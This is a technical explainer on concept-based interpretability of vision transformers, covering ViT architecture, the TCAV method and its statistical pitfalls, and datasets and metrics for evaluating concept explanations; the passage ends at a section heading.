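# Concept-based explanation of vision transformers: TCAV and related methods

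## How a vision transformer classifies an image, and what a concept explanation adds

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "zebra" or "shovel". Most are neural networks with millions of parameters set by training, and nobody can tell from reading the parameters why a picture got its scores. Concept-based explanation is one way to find out. It describes what the network does in terms of image properties that a person can name. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) lists textures, shapes and object parts as typical concepts. For example, the presence of wheels may help explain why a network labelled an image "vehicle".

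The best-known method is Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), from 2017-2018. It uses example images of a concept to find a direction inside the network that represents the concept, then checks whether a class score rises along that direction. TCAV was designed for convolutional networks, the standard image classifiers of the time. Vision transformers, which arrived in 2020, instead represent an image as a sequence of patches. This difference causes most of the difficulty in applying TCAV to them.

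### From pixels to 197 tokens

In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) applied the transformer, a network design from machine translation, to images, changing it as little as they could. A transformer works on a sequence of vectors called tokens. In text, a token stands for a word or part of one. They cut each image into squares and treated each square as a word.

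In the name ViT-B/16, B means "Base" and 16 is the side of a patch in pixels. The model divides an image of height H and width W into HW/P² patches of side P, so a 224 by 224 image gives 14 rows of 14, or 196 patches. Each patch has 16 × 16 pixels with three colour values each, or 768 numbers in total. The network multiplies these numbers by a learned matrix to get the patch token, the vector that represents the patch from then on. This vector also happens to have 768 entries in ViT-B/16, but the larger ViT-L/16 turns the same 768 colour values into a vector with 1,024.

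The network then adds a token to the front of the sequence, for a total of 197 tokens. This [CLS] token (for "class") doesn't represent any patch and starts out the same for every image.

A transformer's operations do not depend on the order of its tokens, so the network also adds a learned position vector to each one. Dosovitskiy and colleagues tested the effect of these vectors on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, by fitting a simple classifier to five images per class. Accuracy was 64.2% with position vectors and 61.4% without them, so the network can classify most of the images correctly without knowing how the patches were arranged. Encoding each patch's row and column gave 64.0%, no better than the 64.2% from numbering the patches in reading order, because the network learns the grid during training and gives neighbouring patches similar position vectors.

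### Attention, the residual stream and the classification head

ViT-B/16 has twelve layers, each with two steps. The first is self-attention, which moves information between tokens. The network computes a query, a key and a value for every token, each a short vector. It compares one token's query with the keys of all 197 tokens, turns the results into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. The formula is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where d is the length of a query, here 64. Each layer runs twelve of these operations in parallel, called attention heads, so one image produces 144 tables of 197 by 197 weights across the twelve layers. The second step is a small two-layer network (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP) that processes each token separately.

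The attention tables are not enough to explain a classification, because attention weights do not directly determine the output, as Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025) note in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*. A large weight on a token with a tiny value vector adds almost nothing, and later layers can undo an earlier head's effect.

Neither step replaces a token. Each one adds its result to what was there:

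z ← z + Attention(Norm(z)), then z ← z + MLP(Norm(z))

where Norm rescales the vector. After twelve layers a token is its starting vector plus 24 additions, and researchers call this running sum the residual stream. It carries a lot. Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, found that most information in a vision transformer travels along it. When they trained models with the additive shortcut missing from one middle block, performance dropped by 4% and the layers before the gap no longer resembled the layers after it.

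The classification head multiplies the final [CLS] vector by a matrix with one row per class. Each result is a logit, the raw score for a class before the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The head uses only the [CLS] vector, so the patch tokens output by the twelfth layer don't affect the classification. A patch can affect it only through attention, which carries information from the patch to the [CLS] token earlier in the network.

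*Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) describes removing concepts from the patch tokens of a vision transformer to see whether the logits would fall, a standard check for convolutional networks. The logits barely changed because the untouched [CLS] token still held information from the original run.

Most signs suggest that the [CLS] token picks up its information late in the network. In an experiment in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022), researchers left the token out of layers 1 to 11, inserted a constant vector in its place at layer 12, and concluded that it captures global information mostly at the last layer. Raghu and colleagues found a compatible pattern, in which the [CLS] token passes through the first half of the network largely unchanged while the patch tokens change a lot, and the reverse happens in the second half.

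Some vision transformers have no [CLS] token and average the patch tokens instead. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that this classifies about as well when the learning rate is tuned for it. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) explains that the class weights in these models also apply directly to every patch token, which gives a heatmap of class evidence. However, Raghu and colleagues found that the patch tokens match their own place in the image less closely than in models with a [CLS] token.

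### What a convolutional network does differently

A convolutional network slides small filters over the image. Each filter produces a channel, which is a map of how strongly the filter's pattern occurs at each position, and later filters take the earlier maps as input. The maps get smaller in deeper layers but keep their spatial layout. The much-studied ResNet-50 ends with 2,048 channels on a 7 by 7 grid. It averages each channel over the 49 positions and passes the resulting 2,048 numbers to the classifier.

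*Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) points out that nearly all methods for finding a concept in part of an image assume that the concept shows up at the same place in the activations. It adds that vision transformers break the direct association between neurons and locations.

The design of a vision transformer does not force a patch token to keep representing its own patch. Even in the lowest layers, some attention heads span most of the image, whereas a convolutional filter covers only a small neighbourhood. But a transformer can learn to keep its tokens localised. Raghu and colleagues compared final-layer tokens with the patches of the input image. In a transformer with a [CLS] token, patch tokens from the interior of the image were most similar to their own patches, while a ResNet's features at a given location resembled patches from a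 broad spread of locations. The transformer can therefore be the better localised of the two.

Vision transformers also offer more choice than convolutional networks about which activations to measure. An activation is the vector of numbers a network computes for an input at a given layer. In a convolutional network, researchers usually measure the channels, pooled or not. One layer of ViT-B/16 holds 197 × 768 = 151,296 numbers, and a researcher may take the [CLS] vector, a single patch token, the average of the patch tokens, or all of the numbers. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026), an audit of one family of heatmap methods, adds attention matrices, attention outputs and MLP activations to these options. Two papers that both report on "layer 9" may therefore have measured different activations.

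### What saliency maps leave out

The older way to explain a classifier's output is a saliency map, a heatmap of the pixels that mattered. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) built theirs from the gradient, the rates at which an output changes when each input changes slightly. They computed the gradient of one class's logit with respect to every pixel and, at each pixel, kept the largest absolute value among the three colour channels. This takes one backward pass through the network. They used the logit because a class's probability can rise just because the scores of other classes fall.

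Combined with colour segmentation, these maps located ImageNet objects with 46.4% error, even though the network was trained without location labels. The winner of that year's challenge had 29.9% error.

Heatmaps don't show which property the network responded to at the bright spot. In bird classification, they usually highlight the head or upper body whatever the species, according to *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022). The user learns that the bird mattered but has to guess whether colour, texture or the shape of the beak decided the classification. Worse, some heatmap methods produced similar maps for a trained network and for one with random weights in a 2018 test cited by *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025).

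*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) gives a good example of what concepts add. A ResNet-50 classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as "shovel", and an ordinary heatmap did not explain the mistake. The researchers' concept method found two influential patterns, which they named "dirt" and "ski pants". Photographs of shovels often show dirt or people in ski pants clearing snow. The names are the researchers' interpretation of example crops, but they at least suggest a mistake one could test for. In a similar case from *Visual-TCAV* (2024), a network labelled an ox "dalmatian", and the concept "spotted" accounted for more than half of the dalmatian logit.

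Concept methods often use the gradient of a class score, as saliency maps do, but take it with respect to an internal activation instead of the input pixels. A concept vector is any direction in activation space that represents a concept, such as "spotted". Concept sensitivity is the rate at which the class score changes as the activation moves along that direction, whereas a saliency map shows how the score changes with each pixel.

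### Represented, used, and where

"The network knows about stripes" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is routinely taken as evidence for another.

It can mean that the network represents stripes, in the sense that someone could detect their presence from its activations. The usual way to test this is with a linear probe, which Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. A probe is a separate classifier, softmax(Wh + b), fitted to the activations h of one layer while the network stays fixed. Alain and Bengio compare it to a thermometer. It measures whether a weighted sum of the activations can pick out information about some factor.

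The presence of information in a network's activations is weak evidence that the network learned it. In one of their own experiments, probes on an untrained network with random weights reduced the error on handwritten digits from 8% to 2%, even though the network had learned nothing about digits.

A stronger claim is that the network uses stripes, so that its output would change if the representation of stripes changed. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, show how much the information that can be decoded from a vision transformer can differ from the information it uses. They trained a ViT-B/32 to count black squares and rectangles on an empty background, and it reached 100% accuracy. Then they ran it on pairs of images, such as one with two objects and a copy with one object removed. Using a technique called activation patching, they copied a token's activation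 from one run into the other, one layer at a time, and checked whether the count flipped. Separately, they trained probes to recover the count from single tokens.

By the middle layers, probes recovered the count from the [CLS] token with over 90% accuracy, yet swapping that token had no effect until the final layers. Probes recovered little from the object tokens in the middle layers, but copying one could flip the answer from 1 to 2, even when it was copied to a position where the same object already stood. In the final layers, probes read the count from the object tokens with over 90% accuracy, but swapping them had no effect. Swapping them in the last layer's output cannot have an effect, because the classification head does not take them as input, but they start to lose influence earlier than that. The evidence comes from one model, 20 image pairs and a toy task, and Huang and Chang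 call their account of the mechanism preliminary, but it is enough to show that a model does not always use the information a probe can decode.

Concept vectors have the same weakness, because they are also fitted to whatever separates the example images. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) audited a skin-cancer classifier, a convolutional network, for reliance on a microscope-lens artefact that had never appeared in its training images. They pasted the artefact into the test images so that it coincided with melanoma more and more often. The linear probe's importance score for the artefact rose to as much as 12% of the total over eighteen candidates, about twice an even share, while the scores from concept activation vectors stayed high and fluctuated. The paper's own method gave less than 1%. The network cannot have learned the artefact as a shortcut, and only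 the test set changed as the probe's score rose. However, an unfamiliar artefact could still affect a network's output, and the researchers were comparing their own method with others.

A third question is where in the image the concept appears. A concept map shows where a concept vector responds, and with patch tokens it is easy to draw, with one value per patch. Interpreting it takes more care, because a response at a patch token shows where the network stores the information, which may not be where the concept appears in the image. In the final layers of the counting model, for example, even background tokens carried the number of objects in the whole image in easily decodable form, because attention had put it there.

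### Concepts built in, discovered or chosen

Methods also differ in where the concepts come from.

Some networks have concepts built in. A concept bottleneck model first computes a score for each concept on a list and then computes the class from those scores alone. The class therefore depends on the scores by construction, but the scores can carry information beyond the concepts they are named after. Lee and colleagues describe this known problem, called leakage, and training favours it when it raises accuracy. Good accuracy also doesn't show that the scores match their names. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) mentions a 2023 result in which random words in place of the concepts did about as well.

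Other methods discover concepts in a trained network without labels. They break its activations into a small number of recurring directions. CRAFT does this by matrix factorisation, while others use a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few learned directions. A person then looks at the images that score highest on a direction and tries to name it. The error in rebuilding the activations from these directions measures how much the explanation misses. Kůr and colleagues prove that if the network's output changes at most L times as fast as the activation, then replacing the activation with its rebuilt version shifts the output by at most L times the rebuilding error, where the shift and the error are both root mean squares over images. L can be large when many layers follow, and the guarantee doesn't show whether anyone can understand the directions.

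TCAV is one of the methods in which a person chooses a concept beforehand and supplies pictures of it. The concept therefore already has a name, but the method can only test concepts that someone thought to test. For example, probably no one would collect photographs of ski pants to find out why a network identifies shovels. Choosing the concept suits an auditor with a definite suspicion, such as a hospital worried about marks left by a particular microscope, provided the test can distinguish a concept the network uses from one that merely appears in the pictures.

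## The original test: stripes and zebras in GoogLeNet and Inception V3

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced TCAV in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. They tested it mostly on GoogLeNet and Inception V3, two convolutional networks that sort ImageNet photographs into classes such as "zebra" and "fire engine". Their standard example tests whether stripes matter to the zebra class. The test requires the trained network, pictures of stripes, pictures of zebras and some random pictures. The network doesn't have to be retrained, and "striped" doesn't have to be one of its classes.

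### From sets of pictures to a score

The analyst chooses a layer and records its activation f(x) for each image x. For a convolutional layer, Kim and colleagues flatten the values of all channels at all positions into one vector. The rest of the network is a function hₖ that turns this activation into the logit for class k.

Next the analyst collects a concept set, such as photographs of striped objects, and a negative set, usually random photographs. A linear classifier learns to separate the activations of the two sets. Its boundary is the flat surface where

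v · f(x) + b = 0

and the vector v, which is perpendicular to this surface and points to the side of the concept set, is the concept activation vector (CAV). Kim and colleagues scale it to length 1. Their code fits the boundary with a linear support vector machine by default, as Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) describe in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, and other ways of fitting the vector can give different directions.

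The classifier's accuracy on new images indicates whether the layer represents the concept, just as a linear probe does. Kim and colleagues found that colours were easy to separate throughout the network, while accuracy for objects and people rose in the higher layers. To find out whether the network uses the concept, they calculate the concept sensitivity from the gradient of the logit with respect to the activation:

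S(x) = lim(ε→0) [hₖ(f(x) + εv) − hₖ(f(x))] / ε = ∇hₖ(f(x)) · v

The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which S(x) is positive:

TCAV score = (number of class-k images with S(x) > 0) / (number of class-k images)

Suppose that a layer holds only two numbers per image and that the CAV for "striped" is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. Five zebra photographs give these results:

| Gradient of the zebra logit | Calculation | Concept sensitivity |
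|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 1.2 + 0.8 | 2.0 |
| (1, −1) | 0.6 − 0.8 | −0.2 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.3 + 0.4 | 0.7 |
| (−1, 2) | −0.6 + 1.6 | 1.0 |
| (3, −2) | 1.8 − 1.6 | 0.2 |

Four of the five are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8.

The score depends only on the signs of the sensitivities, not their sizes. If the first sensitivity were 2,000 instead of 2.0, the score would still be 0.8. It would also be 0.8 if four images had a sensitivity of 0.001 and the fifth had −50, even though a step towards stripes would then lower the zebra logit on average. A concept with a score of 0.9 therefore has a positive effect on a larger share of images than one with 0.6, but not necessarily a stronger effect.

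Counting signs also makes the score sensitive to small changes in the CAV when sensitivities are close to zero. Rotating the CAV by seven degrees, to about (0.5, 0.87), changes the last sensitivity from 0.2 to about −0.2 and lowers the score to 0.6.

Kim and colleagues mention that one could also use the magnitudes, but these have problems too, because a gradient only describes an infinitely small step. In *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021) trained an Inception V3 on lymph-node images in which cancerous tissue had extra contrast. They then changed the contrast of each image by 3% and measured how the prediction moved. When they used TCAV's sensitivities to order pairs of images at an early layer, the order was right 45% of the time, no better than guessing. At three later layers, it was right 68% to 70% of the time. Their own method, which takes an actual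 step along the CAV and reruns the rest of the network, was right 83% to 92% of the time at the same four layers.

For closely related concepts, Kim and colleagues use relative CAVs, where the negative set consists of pictures of the competing concepts, such as dotted and meshed textures when the concept is "striped". This distinguishes the concepts more sharply but changes what the score means, because a relative sensitivity is roughly the difference between the effects of two concepts. If a step towards stripes lowers the logit by 1 and a step towards dots lowers it by 3, the relative sensitivity is about +2. A high relative score can therefore show that stripes have a more positive effect than dots, but it can't show that stripes raise the logit.

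### Why the last layers give only 0 or 1

Suppose that everything after the chosen layer is linear. The logit is then

hₖ(a) = wₖ · a + bₖ

for any activation a, where wₖ and bₖ are fixed numbers that training has set. The gradient is wₖ, whatever the image. Every image therefore has the same concept sensitivity, wₖ · v. If this number is positive, all the zebras count and the score is 1. If it is zero or negative, none of them count and the score is 0. Adding more zebra photographs changes nothing.

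Everything after the last convolutional block of a ResNet-50 is linear, so Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) leave this block out of their TCAV experiments in *Explaining Explainability*. Everything after the final [CLS] vector of a vision transformer is also linear. The last layer's patch tokens are even less suitable because the head doesn't use them. Their gradient is therefore zero and every concept scores 0, the same score as a concept that lowers the logit for every image.

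Averaging over many CAVs can hide the problem. If an analyst fits 500 CAVs at a linear layer, and 350 of them score 1 while the other 150 score 0, the average score is 0.7. This average reflects only disagreement among the CAVs, though it can look like a result about 70% of the zebras.

The effect also sets in gradually. Pfau and colleagues found that their variant of the score became more extreme at layers closer to the output, which they attribute to the remaining network becoming more nearly linear. In the original results, Kim and colleagues report that a concept for race had a stronger signal for the class "ping-pong ball" near the output, and they interpret scores from late layers as more direct influence. Some of that increase might instead come from there being less of the network left after those layers.

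### The significance test and its null

A linear classifier will produce a CAV from any two sets of images, including two random ones. To guard against meaningless CAVs, Kim and colleagues retrain the CAV many times, typically 500, against different batches of random images. They then apply a two-sided t-test, which compares the average of the resulting scores with 0.5:

t = (average score − 0.5) / (s / √n)

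where n is the number of scores and s their standard deviation. They also apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of hypotheses. They use two, so a threshold of 0.05 would become 0.025. If the average differs significantly from 0.5, they treat the concept as related to the class.

The value 0.5 comes from symmetry. Reversing a CAV flips the sign of every sensitivity, so a score of 0.9 becomes 0.1 (as long as no sensitivity is exactly zero). A random direction is as likely as its opposite, so random directions score 0.5 on average. A single random direction can still score far from 0.5, and must do so at a linear layer.

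Later researchers compare the concept's scores with those of actual random CAVs. *Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)* (2023) describes repeatedly contrasting one random set with another to get a control group of scores, then using a t-test to compare these with the concept's scores. Nicolson and colleagues do much the same with 30 CAVs per concept. They use Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different spreads, and require p < 0.01. Their null, the score expected if the concept has no effect, is the average score of the random CAVs at each layer. This average is often very close to 0.5, so using it in place of 0.5 usually matters little. The bigger benefit is that the test accounts for how much random scores vary.

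Neither version solves the problem of sample size. Suppose the scores average 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1. With 10 retrained CAVs, t is 0.6 and the concept fails the test. With 500, t is 4.5 and it passes easily, although the effect is just as small. The 500 CAVs are also not independent evidence, since they all share one concept set. If the same fifty arbitrary photographs were used as the "concept" in all 500 runs, they could also give similar CAVs each time and an average score that differs consistently from 0.5.

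Pfau and colleagues checked how often the test passes concepts that should fail. They ran TCAV on GoogLeNet, testing textures for the class "great white shark" and colours for "apron" because these pairs looked unrelated. Every result was significant, a false positive rate of 100%. They recommend a permutation test, which shuffles the labels of the concept images, refits the vectors and counts how many shuffled scores are at least as extreme as the real one. For sharks this cut TCAV's rate only to 60%, so the t-test was not the only cause of the false positives. Combining the permutation test with their own sensitivity measure gave a rate of 13%, or 0% after correction for multiple tests. Some of the "false" positives could be real, since nobody knows for certain that GoogLeNet ignores colour when it identifies aprons, but a test that passes every concept cannot separate the real ones from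 the false ones.

The number of runs varies a lot in practice. The usage example in Kim and colleagues' code repository sets the number of random experiments to 2. The textbook chapter *Detecting Concepts* uses 10 random sets of 50 images in its zebra example, where "striped" and "zigzagged" pass and "dotted" fails.

### Zebras, fire engines and dumbbells

Kim and colleagues tested all layers of GoogLeNet and the last three of Inception V3 with relative CAVs. They found that red was important for fire engines, stripes for zebras and Siberian huskies for dogsleds. At one GoogLeNet layer, "dotted" also got a high score for zebras, but those CAVs failed the significance test. Among the CAVs that passed, "striped" was always the most important texture. However, when Pfau and colleagues reconstructed the experiment, all of TCAV's results were significant, so the significance test did not separate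 good concepts from bad ones.

These results agree with common sense, which is encouraging but only weak evidence that TCAV works. There was no independent record of what GoogLeNet uses to recognise a zebra. A method that favoured whatever usually appears alongside a class would also pick stripes for zebras and red for fire engines.

The dumbbell result is a bit stronger because two quite different methods suggest the same flaw. Kim and colleagues collected just 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine and found that "arms" mattered more to the class "dumbbell" than the other concepts they tried. Earlier researchers had generated images to excite a network's dumbbell neuron, and the images showed an arm holding the dumbbell. The direct check would be to photograph dumbbells with and without arms and compare the logits.

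TCAV also found the concept "female" highly relevant to the class "apron". An auditor would want to know about such a bias, but photographs of women show more than gender, and a CAV can pick up whatever else they share. This problem is called entanglement when it involves another concept. For example, when Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a CAV for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, presumably because chief executives wear suits. In *Probing the Probes* (2025), images that wrongly triggered a CAV for "building" suggested that it responded to sky.

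Martin (2019) repeated the zebra test on Inception V3 in the Cambridge thesis *Interpretable Machine Learning*, with random photographs as the negative set. At the layer mixed9, one run gave a positive sensitivity for 146 of 150 zebras, a score of 0.97. Martin then fitted 100 CAVs at the same layer, using ten negative sets of 50 images and ten random choices of training images for each. The average score was 0.48, with a standard deviation of 0.284. This average would not differ significantly from 0.5 in the t-test, so stripes would count as unrelated to zebras. At the earlier layer mixed6, the average was 0.83, with a standard deviation of only 0.054.

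Most of the variation at mixed9 came from the choice of negative set, which analysts tend to treat as a formality. An analyst who fitted only one CAV at that layer could therefore have reported widely different results for stripes. The thesis does not exactly replicate the original zebra results, which used relative CAVs.

Using more random images makes the CAV more stable. Wenkmann and Garreau prove, under mild assumptions, that its variance falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random images, and they observed similar behaviour in several networks, including the vision transformer ViT-B/16. The variance of each sensitivity falls at the same rate, but the variance of the TCAV score levelled off in most of their experiments. They attribute this largely to images whose sensitivity is almost exactly zero, because tiny changes in the CAV still flip the sign of that sensitivity,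 however precise the CAV gets.

They recommend splitting the random images into several modestly sized batches, fitting one CAV per batch and averaging the scores. With s batches, the variance falls roughly as 1/s.

Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) object to this in *α-TCAV*. Smaller batches give noisier CAVs, and noise pulls the average score towards 0.5, so real effects look weaker than they are. They propose fitting one CAV to all the images and replacing the yes-or-no count with a gradual one, Φ(S(x)/τ). Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and τ is the standard deviation of that image's sensitivity across repeated fits of the CAV. If τ were 0.2 in the worked example, the zebra with a sensitivity of 0.2 would count as 0.84 instead of 1, and the one with a sensitivity of 2.0 would still count as almost 1.

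A flatter version of the same curve has the same average as the batch method and no larger variance if the noise in the CAV is normally distributed. The two recommendations are compatible. An analyst who keeps the original score should average over several CAVs, and one willing to change it can pool the images. The gradual count still measures confidence in the sign, so it doesn't show how strongly a concept affects the logit.

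### The caption experiment

There was no ground truth for the zebra and dumbbell results, so Kim and colleagues built a dataset with an approximate one. They added a caption to the bottom of photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, then trained four networks, each with a different level of caption noise. At 0% noise the caption always named the right class, so a network could learn to classify by the caption and ignore the rest of the image. At 30% noise each caption had a 30% chance of being replaced with a random word.

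The researchers tested each network on photographs without captions. They concluded that the network used the picture if accuracy stayed high, and that it had depended on the caption if accuracy fell. They then fitted one set of CAVs to pictures of each class and another to captions surrounded by shuffled pixels, and compared the TCAV scores with the accuracies.

The TCAV scores agreed well with accuracy without captions. For cabs, this accuracy was high in all four networks, and the picture concept had the higher TCAV score. For cucumbers, both the accuracy and the picture concept's score rose with the noise level.

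The caption experiment is the original paper's best evidence that TCAV can track what a network uses. It covers four networks and two very different concepts, and the paper shows results for two classes. The ground truth is approximate because removing the caption only tests whether the picture is enough on its own. A network that classifies photographs correctly without captions might still rely on a caption when there is one. Another limitation is that accuracy without captions reflects how much the network depends on the picture, while the TCAV score is the fraction of images with a positive sensitivity, however small. The two moved together in this experiment, but the definition of the score doesn't guarantee that they will.

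### What people learned from saliency maps

Kim and colleagues also tested whether people could get the same information from saliency maps. They recruited 50 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and used two kinds of saliency map, made from the networks trained at 0% and 100% noise. Each worker did six tasks about a single network, one for each combination of class and map type. In each task, the worker looked at four images with their maps, rated the importance of the picture and of the caption on ten-point scales, and then rated their own confidence.

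Workers using the maps correctly identified the more important concept 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Whenever one type of map led workers to the correct concept, the other type did not.

The study is good evidence that people can confidently misread these maps. It doesn't show that people do better with TCAV, because none of the workers saw a TCAV score. It compares untrained workers' judgements with a number the researchers calculated themselves. It also can't distinguish a misleading map from a correct map that people misunderstood.

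A later study did show TCAV results to people. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained image classifiers to rely on an artificial signal, such as a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They checked that the training had worked by adding the signal to other images, and in more than 85% of cases the prediction switched to the class they had tied to the signal.

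They then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment. Some participants saw TCAV results, and others saw saliency maps, a ranking of training images or no explanation. Among participants warned about possible spurious signals, only TCAV helped, and only for signals that were visible in the image. Without the warning, no method helped.

### Diabetic retinopathy

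The paper's medical example is a network that grades photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a treatable disease that can cause blindness. Grades run from 0 (no disease) to 4 (the most severe). Doctors assign grades based on signs such as microaneurysms (tiny bulges in blood vessels) and scars from laser treatment. Kim and colleagues fitted CAVs for these signs and discussed the results with a medical expert.

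For grade 4, TCAV scores were high for the signs that doctors associate with the grade and low for an irrelevant one. This suggests that the network uses medically sensible evidence. However, the finding is open to the same objection as the zebra result, because the signs are common in grade 4 images and everyone hoped the scores would agree with medical knowledge.

For grade 1, the scores partly disagreed with the doctors. HMA, the paper's abbreviation for a type of aneurysm, had a relatively high score, although it is a sign of a higher grade. The network also often graded these mild cases as 2. The expert said she would like to tell the model to put less weight on HMA for grade 1.

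TCAV therefore pointed a specialist to a specific possible fault, which a heatmap of the retina might not have done. But the high score does not by itself explain the error. A high score for grade 1 means that moving towards HMA raises the grade 1 logit, which on its own would push a mild case towards the correct answer. Overgrading would require the grade 2 logit to rise faster, and the score cannot show whether it does because it ignores magnitudes. The CAV for HMA might also respond to the ordinary microaneurysms that do belong to grade 1. Kim and colleagues did not test whether reducing the network's reliance on HMA removed the errors.

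## Datasets and scores used to judge concept explanations

We can't check whether TCAV described the retinopathy network correctly, because nobody knows which signs the network uses. Researchers therefore also test concept methods on data where they know more about the right answer. Labels show only that a concept is in the picture, while masks also mark the pixels the concept covers. If researchers wrote the rule that defines the classes, they have some grounds for saying which concepts an accurate network must use.

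### Photographs with concept labels and masks

*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes Broden as the most common source of concept examples. Broden combines four collections of photographs, about 63,000 images in all, with labels for more than 1,190 concepts. ADE20k and Pascal contribute objects and their parts, OpenSurfaces contributes materials such as wood and glass, and the Describable Textures Dataset contributes patterns such as "striped". Most labels come with masks, but the texture labels apply to whole images.

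COCO has masks for 80 kinds of everyday object, such as dogs, cars and people, in about 123,000 photographs. CUB has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Its 312 attributes describe details such as bill shape, and points mark up to 15 body parts on each bird.

An analyst can test whether a network represents a concept by fitting a probe to the labels in any of these datasets. The masks, and to some extent CUB's points, also help test where a concept vector responds. The datasets don't show which concepts a network uses, because the labels describe only the photographs. For example, a bird expert may need the bill to identify a species that a network recognises by its usual background.

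Masks are harder to use with vision transformers. A mask follows the outline of an object, while a concept map has one value per patch. If a concept fills an 8 by 8 pixel square inside a 16 by 16 patch, even a map that picks the right patch covers four times the concept's area. Because of attention, a token outside the mask can also hold information about the object inside it. Goldberg, Stein and colleagues allowed for this in *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) by taking their examples of tokens without a concept only from images that do not contain the concept. The paper uses COCO, Pascal and OpenSurfaces to test concept vectors in a Llama vision model and in CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions.

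### Pasted objects and rendered scenes

Yang and Kim built BIM (Benchmarking Interpretability Methods, 2019) by pasting objects cut from COCO photographs into photographs of scenes. The dataset has about 100,000 images, such as a dog in a bedroom, made from ten kinds of object and ten kinds of scene. Each image has an object label and a scene label, so a researcher can train one network to classify the object and another to classify the scene. The concept "dog" should matter more to the object network than to the scene network.

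Nicolson and colleagues argue that BIM doesn't reveal whether a network uses a concept, because nobody knows the true relationship between concepts and classes in real images. This is right for a single network, but comparing the two networks still gives some evidence, since only one of them needed the objects to do its task.

CLEVR consists of 100,000 computer-rendered scenes of three to ten simple objects, with the shape, colour, material, size and position of each object recorded. It was designed for answering questions about images, so researchers who want classes have to define them with a rule, such as "contains a red metal cube". If nothing else in the images predicts the class, a network with near-perfect accuracy must respond to red metal cubes in some way, though it need not represent "red", "metal" and "cube" separately. Nicolson and colleagues did not use CLEVR because each image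 takes about four seconds to render. Images in their own simpler dataset, Elements, take 0.004 seconds each.

FunnyBirds (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) has 50,500 rendered images of 50 invented bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. Researchers can test directly whether a network uses the beak by rendering a bird again without it and measuring how far the class score falls. A small fall is harder to interpret, because the other four parts may be enough to identify the species.

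| Dataset | Size | Represented? | Used? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broden | about 63,000 photographs | yes | no | yes, for concepts with masks |
| Pascal (as part of Broden) | 10,103 photographs | yes | no | yes |
| COCO | about 123,000 photographs | yes | no | yes |
| CUB | 11,788 photographs | yes | no | roughly, from points |
| BIM | about 100,000 composites | yes | partly, by comparing two networks | yes |
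| CLEVR | 100,000 renderings | yes | yes, if the rule leaves no shortcut | yes, from object positions |
| FunnyBirds | 50,500 renderings | yes | yes, by removing parts | yes |

### Scores for finding and locating a concept

The simplest score is probe accuracy, the share of images that a probe labels correctly:

accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN)

Here TP and TN count the correct "yes" and "no" answers, and FP and FN count the wrong ones. A useless probe can have high accuracy if the concept is rare. Ramaswamy and colleagues report that dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images. A probe that always answers "no dog" is therefore 88% accurate on Pascal and 99.5% accurate on ADE20k. Testing on equal numbers of images with and without dogs avoids this problem.

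Detection F1 leaves out the correct "no" answers:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

A probe that never finds a dog gets an F1 of 0. But F1 also depends on how common the concept is. A probe that always answers "dog" would score 0.21 on Pascal and 0.01 on ADE20k, so F1 values from different datasets are not directly comparable. Goldberg and colleagues weight each concept's F1 by its frequency when they average, so a method can do well overall while missing the rare concepts.

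To score a concept map, researchers choose a threshold, treat everything above it as the predicted region M, and compare M with the mask G. The usual measure is intersection over union:

IoU = |M ∩ G| / |M ∪ G|

Suppose a mask covers 20 of the 196 patches in ViT-B/16, and a map highlights 30 patches, 15 of them inside the mask. The IoU is 15/35, or 0.43, and F1 is (2 × 15)/(20 + 30), or 0.60. The two scores always rank a pair of maps for one image in the same order, but F1 is higher for any partial overlap.

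*ASCENT-ViT* (2025), which trains vision transformers to use labelled concepts, reports the pixel true-positive rate on CUB and other datasets that mark where concepts appear. This rate is the share of the mask that the map covers, here 15 of 20 patches, or 0.75. It does not penalize highlighting too much, so a map that highlighted all 196 patches would have a perfect rate of 1 but an IoU of only 0.10.

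A high overlap shows that the map matches the object, but not that the object affected the classification. A faithful map can also have a low overlap, for example when the network recognises ships by the sea around them.

### Insertion and deletion

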